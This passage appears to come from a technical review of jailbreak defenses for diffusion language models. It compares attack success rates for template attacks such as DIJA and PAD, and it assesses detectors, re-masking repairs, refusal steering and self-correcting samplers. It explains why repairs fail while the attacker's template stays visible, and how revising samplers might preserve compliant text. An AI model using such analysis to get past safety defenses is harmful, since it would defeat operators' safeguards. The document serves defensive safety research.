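It is less clear whether such a detector responds to harmful text or to a harmful topic. Hazimeh and colleagues trained another classifier on the hidden states of the answer positions and compared its scores with the model's final output. The median score for harmful requests was above 0.99 whether the model complied or refused. That classifier reads the positions before they contain any words, so it can't be expected to predict the outcome. But Lee and colleagues found that most risky tokens stay risky even in failed jailbreaks, so their detector may well flag some drafts that are already refusals. Rewriting a refusal wastes computation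 and gives the model another chance to comply.

### When to check, and how often

Lee and colleagues tested how the timing of the check affects ASR under DIJA, using requests from JailbreakBench and Llama Guard as the judge. ASR was 59.3% when the check came a quarter of the way through generation, at the end of the first of four blocks, and 76% when it came at the end of generation. They label these as results for Dream. Taken at face value, that would make a late check worse than no defense, because undefended Dream had an ASR of 64.3% with the same judge.

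I suspect the Dream label is wrong and the model was LLaDA. In a separate test on LLaDA, a single check after the first block also gave an ASR of exactly 59.3%. The 76% for a late check is close to the 78.0% for LLaDA with no defense. A companion test, also labeled Dream, reports refusal rates of 13% to 17% on XSTest, which is closer to the full defense's 13.8% on LLaDA than to its 23.7% on Dream. If the model was LLaDA, the early check lowered ASR by about 19 points and the late one by about 2, which fits the evidence that early tokens shape the rest of the answer.

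Lee and colleagues conclude that late detection leaves less room for correction. The detector could also be worse at later steps. Hazimeh and colleagues found that a classifier trained on hidden states from one denoising step can do substantially worse at another, so they trained theirs on a mixture of the first 16 steps. Lee and colleagues describe only a first-block classifier and don't say whether they retrained it for the later checks.

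The frequency test compared one check with a check after every block, on LLaDA under DIJA.

| Checks | ASR | XSTest refusals | Computation per answer (trillion operations) | Increase over no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block only | 59.3% | 15.3% | 683 | 19.5% |
| After every block | 52.6% | 15.0% | 797 | 39.4% |

Lee and colleagues see no meaningful advantage in repeated checks and check only once. I find this too dismissive, since the additional gain from repeated checks is 6.7 points, about a third of the gain from the first check. But the additional gain may not be real, because ASR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points in their main test, which used the same defense, attack and judge.

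They attribute the overhead to detection, but the classifier needs only about 4,000 multiplications, so most of the overhead probably comes from rewriting. Each block takes 32 of the run's 128 steps, so rewriting the first block of every answer would add 25% if the rewrite also took 32 steps. On that assumption, an increase of 19.5% means that the detector flagged about 78% of the drafts. Even if every unflagged draft led to a harmful answer, that would explain only 22 percentage points of the 59.3% attack success rate, so at least 37 of every 100 answers would have been harmful after being flagged and rewritten. This rough estimate suggests that failed rewrites are a bigger problem than missed detections.

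### Checking every step, or before the first one

A check doesn't have to wait for a block to end. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, score every masked position at every step, using hidden states that the model has already computed. They average the hidden states of harmful answers and of safe answers to the same prompts, and take the midpoint *m* between the two averages and the direction *v* from safe to harmful. The score of a position with hidden state *h* is

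s = (h − m) · v

A positive score means the position is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. The sampler then shifts the predictions at that position away from a reference set of unsafe texts. This requires no threshold tuning, but it classifies every hidden state as closer to one average or the other, even when the text is a recipe or a math solution that resembles neither. Misclassifying harmless text does limited damage because the size of the shift also depends on how closely the whole draft matches the unsafe texts. On models like LLaDA, the method changes only masked positions, so it can keep the model from committing to harmful tokens but can't remove them afterward. Jeung and colleagues train their model to use an end-of-answer marker as a stop signal, which also works at any step.

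Hazimeh and colleagues check for harm before the model has written anything. Their detector, ReFuse, uses one classifier to score the prompt's hidden states and another to score those of the still-masked answer. If the weighted average of the two scores exceeds a threshold, ReFuse returns a fixed refusal. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on LLaDA in percent. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request.

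| Check | DIJA | PAD | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Prompt only | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| Masked answer only | 6.3 | 12.8 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 11.6 |
| Both (ReFuse) | 8.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Checking the masked answer catches most of the DIJA attacks that the prompt classifier misses, without having to separate the request from the template. The check adds one pass over the prompt, while generating the answer takes 128 denoising steps. On XSTest, refusals rose from 12.2% to 15.6%.

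These results weaken the case for waiting for a draft, at least on LLaDA. Responding safely after detection is also easier with ReFuse, because a fixed refusal is always safe and a rewritten block may not be. But after a false alarm the user loses the whole answer, whereas a rewrite might still have been helpful. A draft check is probably most useful where the early signal is weak. On Dream, 87% of ReNeLLM attacks got past ReFuse, but Lee and colleagues didn't test their classifier on that attack.

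## Re-masking and regenerating an unsafe draft

When a check flags a draft, DiffuGuard re-masks most of the first block at random and regenerates it. Lee and colleagues' defense re-masks the whole first block and most of the user's prompt, then steers the model toward refusal during regeneration. Both reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of template attacks, but in each team's own tests on LLaDA, more than half of DIJA attacks still succeeded.

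### DiffuGuard reopens nine-tenths of the block

To repair a draft, DiffuGuard re-masks a random 90% of the block's positions, excluding the prompt. The sampler then runs 8 extra denoising steps and commits the most confident predictions at each one. During these steps, it sets the raw score of each re-masked position's previous token to minus infinity, so the model can't choose that token there again.

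In the main LLaDA tests, where the block was the whole 128-token answer, re-masking 90% of it means refilling about 115 tokens and leaving the other 13 unchanged. The refill takes 8 steps, which adds only an eighth to the number of steps in the original run. If the tokens are spread evenly, the refill commits about 14 per step, seven times the original rate of 2.

Speed matters because the model can't coordinate its predictions within a single pass. Suppose it gives the next two words a 40% chance of being "I am", 30% of "We are" and 30% of "You are". The most probable first word is "I", at 40%, and the most probable second word is "are", at 60%. If the sampler commits both in one pass, it writes "I are", even though the model gave that phrase no probability. Committing 14 tokens at once creates many more chances for such clashes than committing 2.

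### What the ban on old tokens prevents

Suppose the museum from the first section is closed on Mondays, but the draft reads "Yes it is open on Mondays all year". The repair re-masks seven of the eight positions and keeps "Mondays". The model could then write "Sure they do welcome visitors Mondays year round". Every re-masked position has a new token, but the answer is still wrong.

The ban only blocks each old token at its old position. It allows synonyms, and it allows the same word one place to the left, like "year" in the example, so a harmful instruction can return as a paraphrase. The ban guarantees only that the new text isn't a copy of the old one. This may still help, because the old tokens were the model's own top choices, and a refill in a similar context would probably restore many of them. Li and colleagues didn't test the repair without the ban, so we don't know how much of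 the benefit comes from it.

The ban also applies to harmless tokens. DiffuGuard's trigger depends only on the prompt, so a flagged draft may already be a refusal. In that case, the repair bans "sorry" from the position where the model had put it.

The published algorithm also re-masks end-of-answer markers. If a ten-token refusal is followed by 118 markers, the algorithm would re-mask about 106 of them and force the model to put a different token in each position. The sampler would then cut the text at the first remaining marker, typically about nine or ten tokens after the refusal should have ended.

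This might help explain an odd result for Dream. Lee and colleagues attacked it by putting a long jailbreak text in front of requests from JailbreakBench. ASR was 0% without a defense and 35.4% with DiffuGuard. If DiffuGuard treated the jailbreak text as a template, it would have rewritten refusals with the refusal words banned. But most of these answers were broken, and the judges may have reacted to fragments.

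### A few leftover tokens go a long way

Li and colleagues varied the share of positions that the repair re-masks, which does not affect which prompts are flagged. The table gives ASR in percent. The top row shows DiffuGuard's results without the repair module, and the 90% row shows its main results.

| Share reopened | Tokens kept out of 128 | LLaDA, PAD | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, PAD | Dream, DIJA |
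|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 128 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 80.2 |
| 75% | 32 | 88.1 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 22.5 |
| 85% | 19 | 79.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 14.6 |
| 90% | 13 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 31.2 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 6 | 30.8 | 26.5 | 11.8 | 4.1 |

Under PAD on LLaDA, re-masking and regenerating three-quarters of the answer barely lowers ASR. Raising the re-masked share from 90% to 95%, which leaves 6 original tokens instead of 13, cuts ASR by nearly half. The model fills in about 15 tokens per step at 95% and 14 at 90%, so extra garbling from faster generation is unlikely to explain the drop.

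A more likely reason is that the kept tokens act as a small template. Thirteen words from a harmful answer, scattered over 128 positions, resemble the fixed text that PAD and DIJA plant. In Wang and colleagues' planting experiments, LLaDA responded to a phrase of compliance even when it was placed three-quarters of the way through the answer.

Li and colleagues don't report results for re-masking 100% of the draft, which would amount to discarding it and starting again in 8 steps, with the old answer banned word for word.

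### Repairing the attacker's text as well as the model's

Li and colleagues describe the repair as re-masking only non-prompt positions, so even re-masking all of the model's own words would leave the attack template in place. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf and colleagues tested what happens when the repair may also overwrite the attacker's fixed text. They ran both versions on Dream under DIJA, with 100 requests from the HarmBench test set. They used the HarmBench classifier to assess whether the jailbreak succeeded and Llama Guard to assess whether the text was unsafe.

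| Repair | ASR (HarmBench classifier) | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 80.7% | 11 |
| Generated text only | 69.3% | 81.3% | 47 |
| Generated and fixed text | 33.3% | 84.0% | 537 |

Overwriting the template looks far more effective by the HarmBench classifier, but useless by Llama Guard. The two may disagree because text with a perplexity of 537 is close to unreadable. Such text probably doesn't carry out the request, but it may still contain enough harmful vocabulary for Llama Guard to flag it. If so, the fall to 33.3% mostly reflects incoherent answers rather than refusals.

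The comparison is also uneven because the two versions used different thresholds for the check. The number of model passes roughly indicates how often each version repaired a draft. Under DIJA, the version limited to generated text used 5.5 more passes per answer than undefended Dream. If a check takes one pass and a repair takes eight, it repaired a little over half of the drafts. Some of its weakness therefore comes from leaving the other drafts unrepaired.

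Under PAD, the version that could not overwrite fixed text used exactly one extra pass, so it seems never to have repaired anything. Its ASR of 49.0% (51.7% without a defense) therefore does not measure the effect of repair. The version that could overwrite fixed text used nine extra passes under PAD, which is consistent with a repair every time. It lowered ASR to 12.0% but raised perplexity from 9 to 687.

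In another retest, DiffuGuard's effect depended heavily on the model and the attack. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, ran DiffuGuard on WildJailbreak requests with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. Under DIJA, ASR fell from 61.7% to 6.4% on Dream but only from 59.5% to 51.7% on LLaDA. Under PAD, ASR rose slightly on both models. In other tests, Dream's answers with DiffuGuard were mostly broken, so the 6.4% may be largely due to unreadable text.

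LLaDA's answers under DIJA stay readable, and the benefit there is much smaller than the 47 points Li and colleagues measured. Block size might explain part of the gap in some retests. With the 32-token blocks that Lee and colleagues used, DiffuGuard would have rewritten about 29 tokens, and the last 96 would have been generated normally with the template still in context. Lee and colleagues measured a fall from 85.5% to 76.5%.

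### Re-masking the prompt and steering the rewrite

When Lee and colleagues' classifier flags the first 32-token block, their system re-masks all 32 tokens and 80% of the attacker's prompt. According to the published algorithm, the model then regenerates all the re-masked positions, including those in the prompt.

Steering runs through the whole generation, whether or not the classifier has flagged anything. At each step *t*, the system averages the hidden states of the committed tokens at one layer (or of the masked positions, if nothing has been committed yet). It compares this average h̄_t with a direction v_gate that indicates risk, and turns the result into a gate between 0 and 1:

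g_t = clip((h̄_t · v_gate − τ) / δ, 0, 1)

The function "clip" replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The gate sets how far the system moves the hidden state of each masked position *j* toward refusal at another layer:

h_j ← h_j + g_t · α · r · v_steer

Here v_steer is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and *r* is a scale factor for the layer. Lee and colleagues set α to 1, and on LLaDA the threshold τ is 7. If δ were 2, a draft with a risk score of 6 would get no steering, a score of 8 would get half strength, and a score of 9 or more would get full strength. A harmless draft should mostly stay below the threshold, so the model can write it without steering.

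On LLaDA, the gate reads layer 18 and the steering acts at layer 25, so one pass through the network can do both. For Dream, Lee and colleagues list layer 17 for the gate and layer 14 for the steering. One pass can't do both in this case, because it has already gone through layer 14 when the gate's score becomes available. An implementation for Dream would need a second pass or the score from the previous step.

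### What each part contributes

Lee and colleagues removed one component at a time on LLaDA under DIJA, using requests from JailbreakBench and averaging two judges.

| Version | ASR | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 85.5% | – |
| Without detection | 84.0% | 1.5 |
| Without prompt re-masking | 82.0% | 3.5 |
| Without steering | 73.5% | 12.0 |
| Full method | 63.4% | 22.1 |

Detection triggers the re-masking, so the version without detection presumably only steers. If so, steering alone does almost nothing against DIJA. Rewriting the first block under steering, with the prompt intact, does little more, and the 3.5-point difference could be chance. Rewriting begins to work when most of the prompt is gone, and steering adds a further 10 points only in that case. As long as the attacker's text remains in the model's input, it seems to outweigh steering toward refusal.

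An earlier, more selective version of the defense scored each token after generation, re-masked only those above a threshold, and repeated this for several rounds without changing the prompt. On JailbreakBench under DIJA, it lowered ASR from 72% to 67% on LLaDA and from 28% to 23% on Dream. In the same table, ASR for Dream on AdvBench, another set of requests, falls from 99.2% to 0.2%. That comparison is unreliable because the undefended figure is identical to the one in Li and colleagues' paper and was probably copied from it, and the two teams used different judges.

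In the current version, when Lee and colleagues raised the share of the prompt that the system re-masks from 60% to 100%, ASR under DIJA fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, with Llama Guard as the judge. As with their timing test, the results are labeled Dream, but the model was probably LLaDA. If so, re-masking 60% of the prompt had almost no effect, since undefended LLaDA had an ASR of 78.0% with this judge.

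Refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0% over the same range. Lee and colleagues infer from this that harmless intent survives the loss of part of the prompt better than a jailbreak does. That explanation can't hold at 100%, where none of the prompt remains. A simpler explanation is that the classifier flags few harmless drafts.

The refusal rate could also fail to reflect damage. Under the judge's instructions, any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". If a false alarm erased most of a question about stopping a frozen computer program, and the model then wrote about something else, the test would not count that as a refusal.

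Tasks with a checkable answer are more revealing. With the full method, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 73.0%. A model can't solve a word problem when most of the problem's numbers are missing, so false alarms on about 12% of the problems it would otherwise have solved could explain the whole drop, though steering might have caused some of it.

### Why reopening part of the text is weak

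The best controlled evidence on partial rewriting comes from a question-answering study that did not involve harmful content. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested whether a diffusion model can change its answer when new evidence arrives during generation. They gave Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA (a newer version of LLaDA) 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages.

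They divided the text into a slot for evidence, a stretch of reasoning and a final answer. The evidence arrived at step 20 of 32, by which time the model had written much of its reasoning without it. At step 24, they either left the text alone, re-masked only the answer, or re-masked both the reasoning and the answer. The evidence stayed in place in all three cases.

| Text reopened | Accuracy with correct evidence |
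|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% |
| Answer only | 55.6% |
| Reasoning and answer | 96.7% |

When only the answer was re-masked, the model often regenerated the same choice from its old reasoning, even though the text contradicting it was visible. When the reasoning was re-masked too, the evidence determined the answer. The extra regeneration didn't improve accuracy on its own. When the evidence was replaced with a notice that it was missing, re-masking everything gave 33.6% accuracy, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

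Liao and Li also tried to repair answers by reopening fewer tokens. They ranked the reasoning tokens by how much removing each one changed the model's current answer, then reopened only the most influential. On a smaller set of 50 questions with Dream and LLaDA, reopening the top three-quarters gave 70% accuracy, compared with 46% for reopening the answer alone and 99% for reopening everything. The ranking identified tokens that mattered, since it did better than choosing at random, but the remaining quarter was still enough to keep many answers from changing.

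Another experiment indicates that coherent text has a stronger hold than the same words in disorder. Liao and Li took reasoning that a model had written under the opposite evidence, transplanted it into a second run on the same question, and had the model fill in the answer again. With correct evidence in view, the transplant lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0%. Intact reasoning moved answers 28.3 points further toward the choice it supported than a shuffled copy did. (A shuffled copy is also less fluent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from that of fluency.)

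### What carries over to harmful text

The mechanism should also apply to harmful drafts, because the models are of the same kind, two of them are identical, and all follow the same rule that committed tokens stay visible. The sharp improvement near a complete reset also resembles DiffuGuard's results, where reopening 75% of a draft had little effect under PAD and reopening 95% had a large one. But it is an inference that a harmful draft constrains the model the way mistaken reasoning does. Liao and Li studied short factual answers, and they say in their limitations section that the results don't establish the mechanism for long-form text.

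After the reset, Liao and Li's models had fresh, correct evidence to follow. When DiffuGuard reopens a block, however, the only new information is the ban, and the harmful request and the template are still there.

Their test with false evidence is a closer parallel. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one in the supporting text, and after a full reset the models chose the false answer 90.0% of the time. A model regenerates re-masked text based on whatever remains visible, which in a template attack is the attacker's writing. This would explain why Lee and colleagues gain so little from rewriting the block until they also erase most of the prompt.

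Models may differ in how strongly earlier text influences what they regenerate. When Liao and Li replaced the multiple-choice format with short free-form answers, reopening the reasoning raised LLaDA's exact-match accuracy from 8% to 54%. Dream's rose only from 65% to 66%, because reopening the answer had already been enough. This fits DiffuGuard's results under DIJA, where reopening 75% of the draft reduced ASR to 22.5% on Dream but only to 63.3% on LLaDA. The comparison is uncertain, however, because Dream tends to produce broken text under DiffuGuard.

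A complete reset also has little advantage over starting from scratch. When Liao and Li put the evidence in the prompt and generated a whole new response, LLaDA scored 57%, about the same as after the reset. A defense that works only if it re-masks nearly the whole draft is therefore similar to discarding the draft and generating a new one.

### Missed detections or failed repairs

Lee and colleagues' classifier ranks drafts with a near-perfect AUROC, yet 63.4% of DIJA attacks on LLaDA still succeed. One possible reason is that the classifier, which was trained on WildJailbreak, transfers poorly to the drafts that template attacks produce. Another is that it flags the draft correctly, but the rewrite is also harmful.

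The experiments that vary how much text is re-masked can help separate the two, since the amount doesn't affect which drafts the system flags. A harmful draft that goes unflagged stays harmful at every setting, so the lowest ASR in each experiment is an upper limit on missed detections, apart from chance variation between runs.

For Lee and colleagues' defense, that limit is 26.5%, the ASR they measured when the system erased the whole prompt. At the standard setting of 80%, ASR on LLaDA was 58.3% with the same judge. If the experiment used LLaDA, at least 32 of every 100 attacks succeeded because the system flagged the draft but then rewrote it into another harmful answer. The previous section's rough estimate from compute use also suggests that most failures happened this way.

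DiffuGuard's results are similar. On LLaDA under DIJA, ASR was 51.9% when the repair reopened 90% of the block and 26.5% when it reopened 95%, so failed repairs account for at least 25 points of the 51.9%. Under PAD, they account for at least 29 of 59.6 points. These minimums hold even if the heavier repair lowers ASR by garbling the text, because the system repairs only drafts it has flagged.

Poor transfer could still explain much of what remains. Reporting ASR separately for flagged and unflagged drafts would settle this, but neither team does so. The same arithmetic also gives a benchmark for any repair. If Lee and colleagues' system had replaced every flagged draft with a fixed refusal, its ASR on these DIJA attacks would have been at most about 26.5%, less than half its ASR when it rewrote them.

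## Samplers that correct their own mistakes, and whether they correct harmful text

DiffuGuard and the defense by Lee and colleagues re-mask a draft when a check flags it as harmful. Other samplers re-mask tokens to fix garbled numbers, bad grammar and broken code. These samplers, though built to improve accuracy, might also give an operator some protection against harmful text, depending on the signal they use to choose which tokens to re-mask.

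### Re-masking by chance

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, introduced ReMDM, a sampler that gives each committed token a small chance of becoming a mask again at every step. Let α_t be the share of tokens that should be in place at time *t*, which rises from 0 to 1 over the run. In a step from time *t* to time *s*, the probabilities are:

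P(committed token becomes a mask) = σ_t

P(masked position receives a token) = (α_s − (1 − σ_t) · α_t) / (1 − α_t)

Setting σ_t = 0 gives the standard sampler, which never re-masks committed tokens. Suppose a 100-token answer has 50 committed tokens and should have 60 after the next step. The standard sampler fills each of the 50 masks with probability 0.2, which adds 10 tokens on average. With σ_t = 0.1, ReMDM re-masks 5 committed tokens on average and fills each of the 50 masks with probability 0.3, which adds 15. Both samplers average 60 committed tokens, so the model's input has the same mix of masks and words as in training, and ReMDM works on existing models without retraining.

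In one variant, σ_t also depends on confidence. Each committed token gets a weight proportional to exp(−ψ), where ψ is the probability it had when the sampler last committed it. Because ψ lies between 0 and 1, this only mildly favors re-masking low-confidence tokens, and the sampler is at most 2.7 times as likely to re-mask the lowest-confidence token as the highest-confidence one.

Wang, Schiff and colleagues tested ReMDM on a model trained on web text, using MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4,096 steps, ReMDM scored 0.656 and the standard sampler scored 0.035. An autoregressive model with the same architecture scored 0.760. The gains on LLaDA-8B were much smaller, with accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rising from 45.2% to 46.1%.

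They also warn against using perplexity to measure the quality of re-masked text. A text that only repeated the word "love" had a perplexity of 1.5, which would normally indicate excellent writing.

### Training a model to find its errors

In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built RemeDi by adding a second stream of layers to LLaDA. This stream scores how likely each position's token is to be right. At each step, the sampler ranks all positions by this score, including those with committed tokens, and masks everything below a cutoff. The number of positions it keeps rises steadily, so the answer still gets finished.

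To train the score, Huang and colleagues masked part of a correct text and swapped some of the remaining tokens for random ones. Halfway through the noise schedule, a 100-token text has about 50 masks, 5 wrong tokens and 45 right ones. The target score is 0 for a wrong token, 1 for a right one and, for a mask, the probability the model gives to the correct token. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in math and code and, for open-ended questions, answers that a separate model rated highly.

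RemeDi solved 89.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.3% for LLaDA. Much of that gain probably comes from the additional training. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with their re-masking version on the same data. On GSM8K, accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 83.6% with re-masking. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it was 40.1% and 42.7%.

Frequent re-masking also does not guarantee a correct answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, RemeDi re-masked about 9 tokens per 32-token block and got 86% right. On the hardest problems, it re-masked about 14 tokens per block and got 19% right.

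### Replacing a token or re-masking it

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces committed tokens directly, without re-masking them first. It uses two confidence thresholds. The sampler fills a masked position if the confidence of the top prediction there exceeds the first threshold. It replaces a committed token if the top prediction for that position is a different token and its confidence exceeds the second.

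Because the sampler can fix mistakes later, it can commit tokens sooner. In its fast mode, the 100-billion-parameter version produced 5.93 tokens per pass through the network, compared with 3.08 for LLaDA2.0. Their average benchmark scores were almost the same, at 72.3 and 72.4 respectively.

Yao (2026) points out in *Targeted Remasking* that this rule can leave an obvious error in place. In "He felt very purple", LLaDA2.1 gives "purple" a probability of 0.002%, but "purple" stays because the best alternatives, "sad" at 12% and "happy" at 11%, don't reach the 50% threshold. Yao's sampler turns the suspect token back into a mask and lets the model predict it again once more of the text has settled.

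Yao tried three triggers for reopening a committed token: a low current probability, a sharp fall in probability from one step to the next, and the trigger that LLaDA2.1 already uses. The main tests used low current probability, with a threshold of 30%. Each position could reopen only once, and at most a quarter of the committed tokens could reopen in a single step.

Accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary math problems, rose from 82.3% to 88.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fixing answers with correct reasoning but a garbled final number, such as 188 in place of 18. Those errors fell from 155 to 91, while reasoning errors fell from 39 to 38. Accuracy barely changed on most of the other eleven benchmarks, and it fell from 64% to 61% on the coding test HumanEval+.

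### Answers that are stable but wrong

DiffusionGemma, an open model with 25.2 billion parameters, uses random tokens instead of masks. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model starts with 256 random tokens. At each step, the sampler keeps the tokens with the lowest entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and replaces the others with new random ones. Any token can change until all 256 are finished, after which they stay fixed. The sampler stops early if the predictions are very confident on average and the most probable text is the same for two steps in a row.

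*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes the model correcting its own answer. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In other cases it committed to an early answer and couldn't change it. Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may require the model to stay uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has stopped changing.

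In *LOCKR*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) looked for cases in which the model settles on an answer too early. They called a math answer locked if it stayed the same throughout the second quarter of the generation steps. By the midpoint, 15% to 61% of generations had locked onto a wrong answer, depending on the model and the problem set.

LOCKR tested whether hidden states reveal more than confidence does by pairing right and wrong locked answers that looked alike on 18 measures of confidence, uncertainty and stability. A classifier using those 18 measures reached an AUROC of at most 0.65, while LOCKR's classifier, which follows the hidden states over several steps, reached 0.77 to 0.84. Part of this gap comes from the matching, which removes most of the confidence differences that would normally help the first classifier. The test shows that hidden states contain extra information, but it understates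 how useful confidence is on ordinary problems.

When LOCKR's classifier estimates a high risk, the system goes back to saved drafts, re-masks the text around the answer and completes eight alternative versions. Another classifier helps choose among them. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 5.4 points across five combinations of model and problem set, using 1.8 to 2.6 times the computation.

### Why an error signal can miss harm

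Samplers like these could plausibly make models safer too. A safety-trained model should have less than full confidence in a compliant word, and reopening low-confidence words gives a refusal another chance. The traces by Wang, Shi and colleagues offer some support, since even LLaDA's unsafe answers nearly always had a refusal word as the top prediction at some point. A self-correcting sampler could use that signal even at positions it had already filled.

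The model may be confident in the harmful token, which makes the token hard to correct. LLaDA's commitment rule favors the most confident predictions, so a compliant word committed early probably had a high probability. The model then fits the text it generates afterward to that word, which should make the word even more probable.

Suppose a model has complied with a harmful request, and its draft begins "Sure, here are the 7 steps". It now gives "Sure" a probability of 96% but "7" only 22%, because "5" has become more likely, at 60%. The table applies four of the rules to "Sure" and "7", assuming that each token had its current probability when the sampler committed it.

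| Rule | "7" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| ReMDM, equal chance | May reopen | Equally likely to reopen |
| ReMDM, weighted by confidence | May reopen | About half as likely to reopen |
| LLaDA2.1, replacement above 50% | Becomes "5" | Stays |
| Yao, re-masking below 30% | Reopens | Stays |

The two threshold rules replace the number but keep the text that complies with the request. If "5" is correct, the harmful answer is now more accurate, so a self-correcting sampler could even make a successful jailbreak more useful to the attacker.

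Yao gives a harmless example of how one wrong word can make a model confident in another. Given "I went to France and visited the ___ Tower", LLaDA2.1 predicts "Eiffel" with 97% confidence. If a mask hides the country, "Eiffel" still gets 82%. If an error has put "Japan" there, the model predicts "Tokyo" at 91%. A 30% threshold would never reopen "Tokyo" while "Japan" remains. A harmful answer probably resembles this case more than it resembles a garbled digit, because its sentences support one another.

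ReMDM chooses tokens at random, so it can re-mask "Sure" however confident the model is, but the model would probably fill in the same word again. Wang, Schiff and colleagues argue that re-masking a good token does little damage because the model can usually use the surrounding text to restore it or choose another good one. In a compliant draft, the surrounding text would likewise lead the model to restore "Sure". Another problem is that in the 4,096-step test, ReMDM started re-masking only when about 90% of the text was in place, well after the early steps in which a refusal word has most of its effect.

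DiffusionGemma is harder to predict. Its sampler ranks tokens by entropy and stops keeping them once their total passes 0.1. A prediction that gives one token a 96% probability has an entropy of at least about 0.17, so the sampler can keep at most one such token per step. The sampler would often replace "Sure" with a random token until the model was almost certain of it, which might leave more time for a refusal to form. However, the model also receives its previous predictions as input, so randomizing a token doesn't erase an earlier preference for it.

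The claim that compliant tokens stay confident is an inference, because none of these papers tracks their probability during a jailbreak. Lee and colleagues tracked how risky tokens were, not how probable. Recording the probability of each committed compliance token throughout a set of successful jailbreaks would test the claim directly. If that probability often fell below 30%, Yao's sampler would reopen those tokens, and the case for a safety benefit would be much stronger than the example suggests.

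### Using a harm score in place of an error score

To turn these samplers into defenses, a developer would have to make them reopen tokens for being harmful rather than for being wrong. If a detector gave "Sure" a harm score of 0.8 and the digit 0.1, a sampler that reopens anything above 0.5 would now reopen "Sure" and keep the digit. The score has to depend on context, because "Sure" is harmless at the start of a recipe. A classifier that reads hidden states, like the ones that check partial drafts, could provide this score.

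Each sampler has an obvious place for such a score. ReMDM allows a different σ_t for every token, so the chance of re-masking could rise with the score. RemeDi's training could use fluent harmful continuations as the tokens to reject, instead of random swaps. This would be a big change, since a harmful sentence may not look out of place the way a random word usually does. LOCKR's classifiers could learn from safe and harmful runs instead of right and wrong answers.

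A better signal would not settle how much text to reopen. DiffuGuard's repair worked best when it reopened nearly the whole draft. Yao's limits, which help preserve accuracy, rule out reopening that much text. On a sample of 100 CMATH problems, the recommended setting re-masked about 69 tokens per answer and reached 93% accuracy, while settings that re-masked more than 1,000 times per answer scored below 88%. A version triggered by harmful text would need much looser limits for flagged drafts than for ordinary ones.

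LOCKR can only choose among the rewrites it generates. On matched math problems with LLaDA-2, it scored 57.2%, and would have scored only 71.7% if it had always chosen the best one. A safety version would fail whenever all eight rewrites were harmful, which seems quite possible because each rewrite keeps most of an earlier draft. Adding a fixed refusal as a ninth option would guarantee one safe choice, but the classifier would still have to pick it.

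### A refusal can be revised too

With a standard sampler, a committed "Sorry" is permanent, which helps keep the rest of the answer safe. A sampler that can revise its text doesn't guarantee that "Sorry" will stay. LLaDA2.1 would replace "Sorry" with "Sure" if the model's probability for "Sure" rose above 50%. If ReMDM re-masked each token with a 2% chance per step, "Sorry" would have a 73% chance of being re-masked at least once in 64 steps.

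Most re-masked refusals would probably be regenerated as refusals, because the refusal signal was fairly stable in LLaDA's safe answers. The risk of losing the refusal is likely greatest for disguised requests, where refusal and compliance can compete in the early steps.

Math results show that revision can introduce errors as well as fix them. Yao's sampler corrected 104 CMATH answers that LLaDA2.1 had got wrong, but made 39 right answers wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested a ReMDM baseline on LLaDA-2 with problems chosen so that half of the answers were right at the midpoint. The baseline finished with 48.5% right on one set and 45.8% on another, so it made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

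A sampler could use a harm score to re-mask compliant text and lock refusals in place, but mistaken refusals would then become permanent too. If a user asked how to kill a frozen program and the model produced an early "Sorry", the refusal would stand even if the model later classified the question as harmless.

### Missing safety tests

A limited search of research preprints found no jailbreak tests of DiffusionGemma or the LLaDA2 models. The search didn't cover model cards, where developers often publish safety results, so such tests may exist. Lee and colleagues tested their re-masking defense only on older models without built-in revision.

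The published benchmarks for the newer models mostly measure capability. Bie and colleagues list 33, and even the three in the "Agent & Alignment" category measure instruction following and the use of software functions. Google DeepMind's main comparison of DiffusionGemma with other models covers math, coding, knowledge, images, instruction following and agent tasks.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a monitor that reads DiffusionGemma's output can work out what influenced the model's behavior. They found it about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, the autoregressive model whose final weights it started from. This test doesn't measure how often DiffusionGemma complies with harmful requests. The model may have inherited Gemma 4's refusals, as Li and colleagues suspect Dream did from Qwen, but the conversion to diffusion could also have weakened them.

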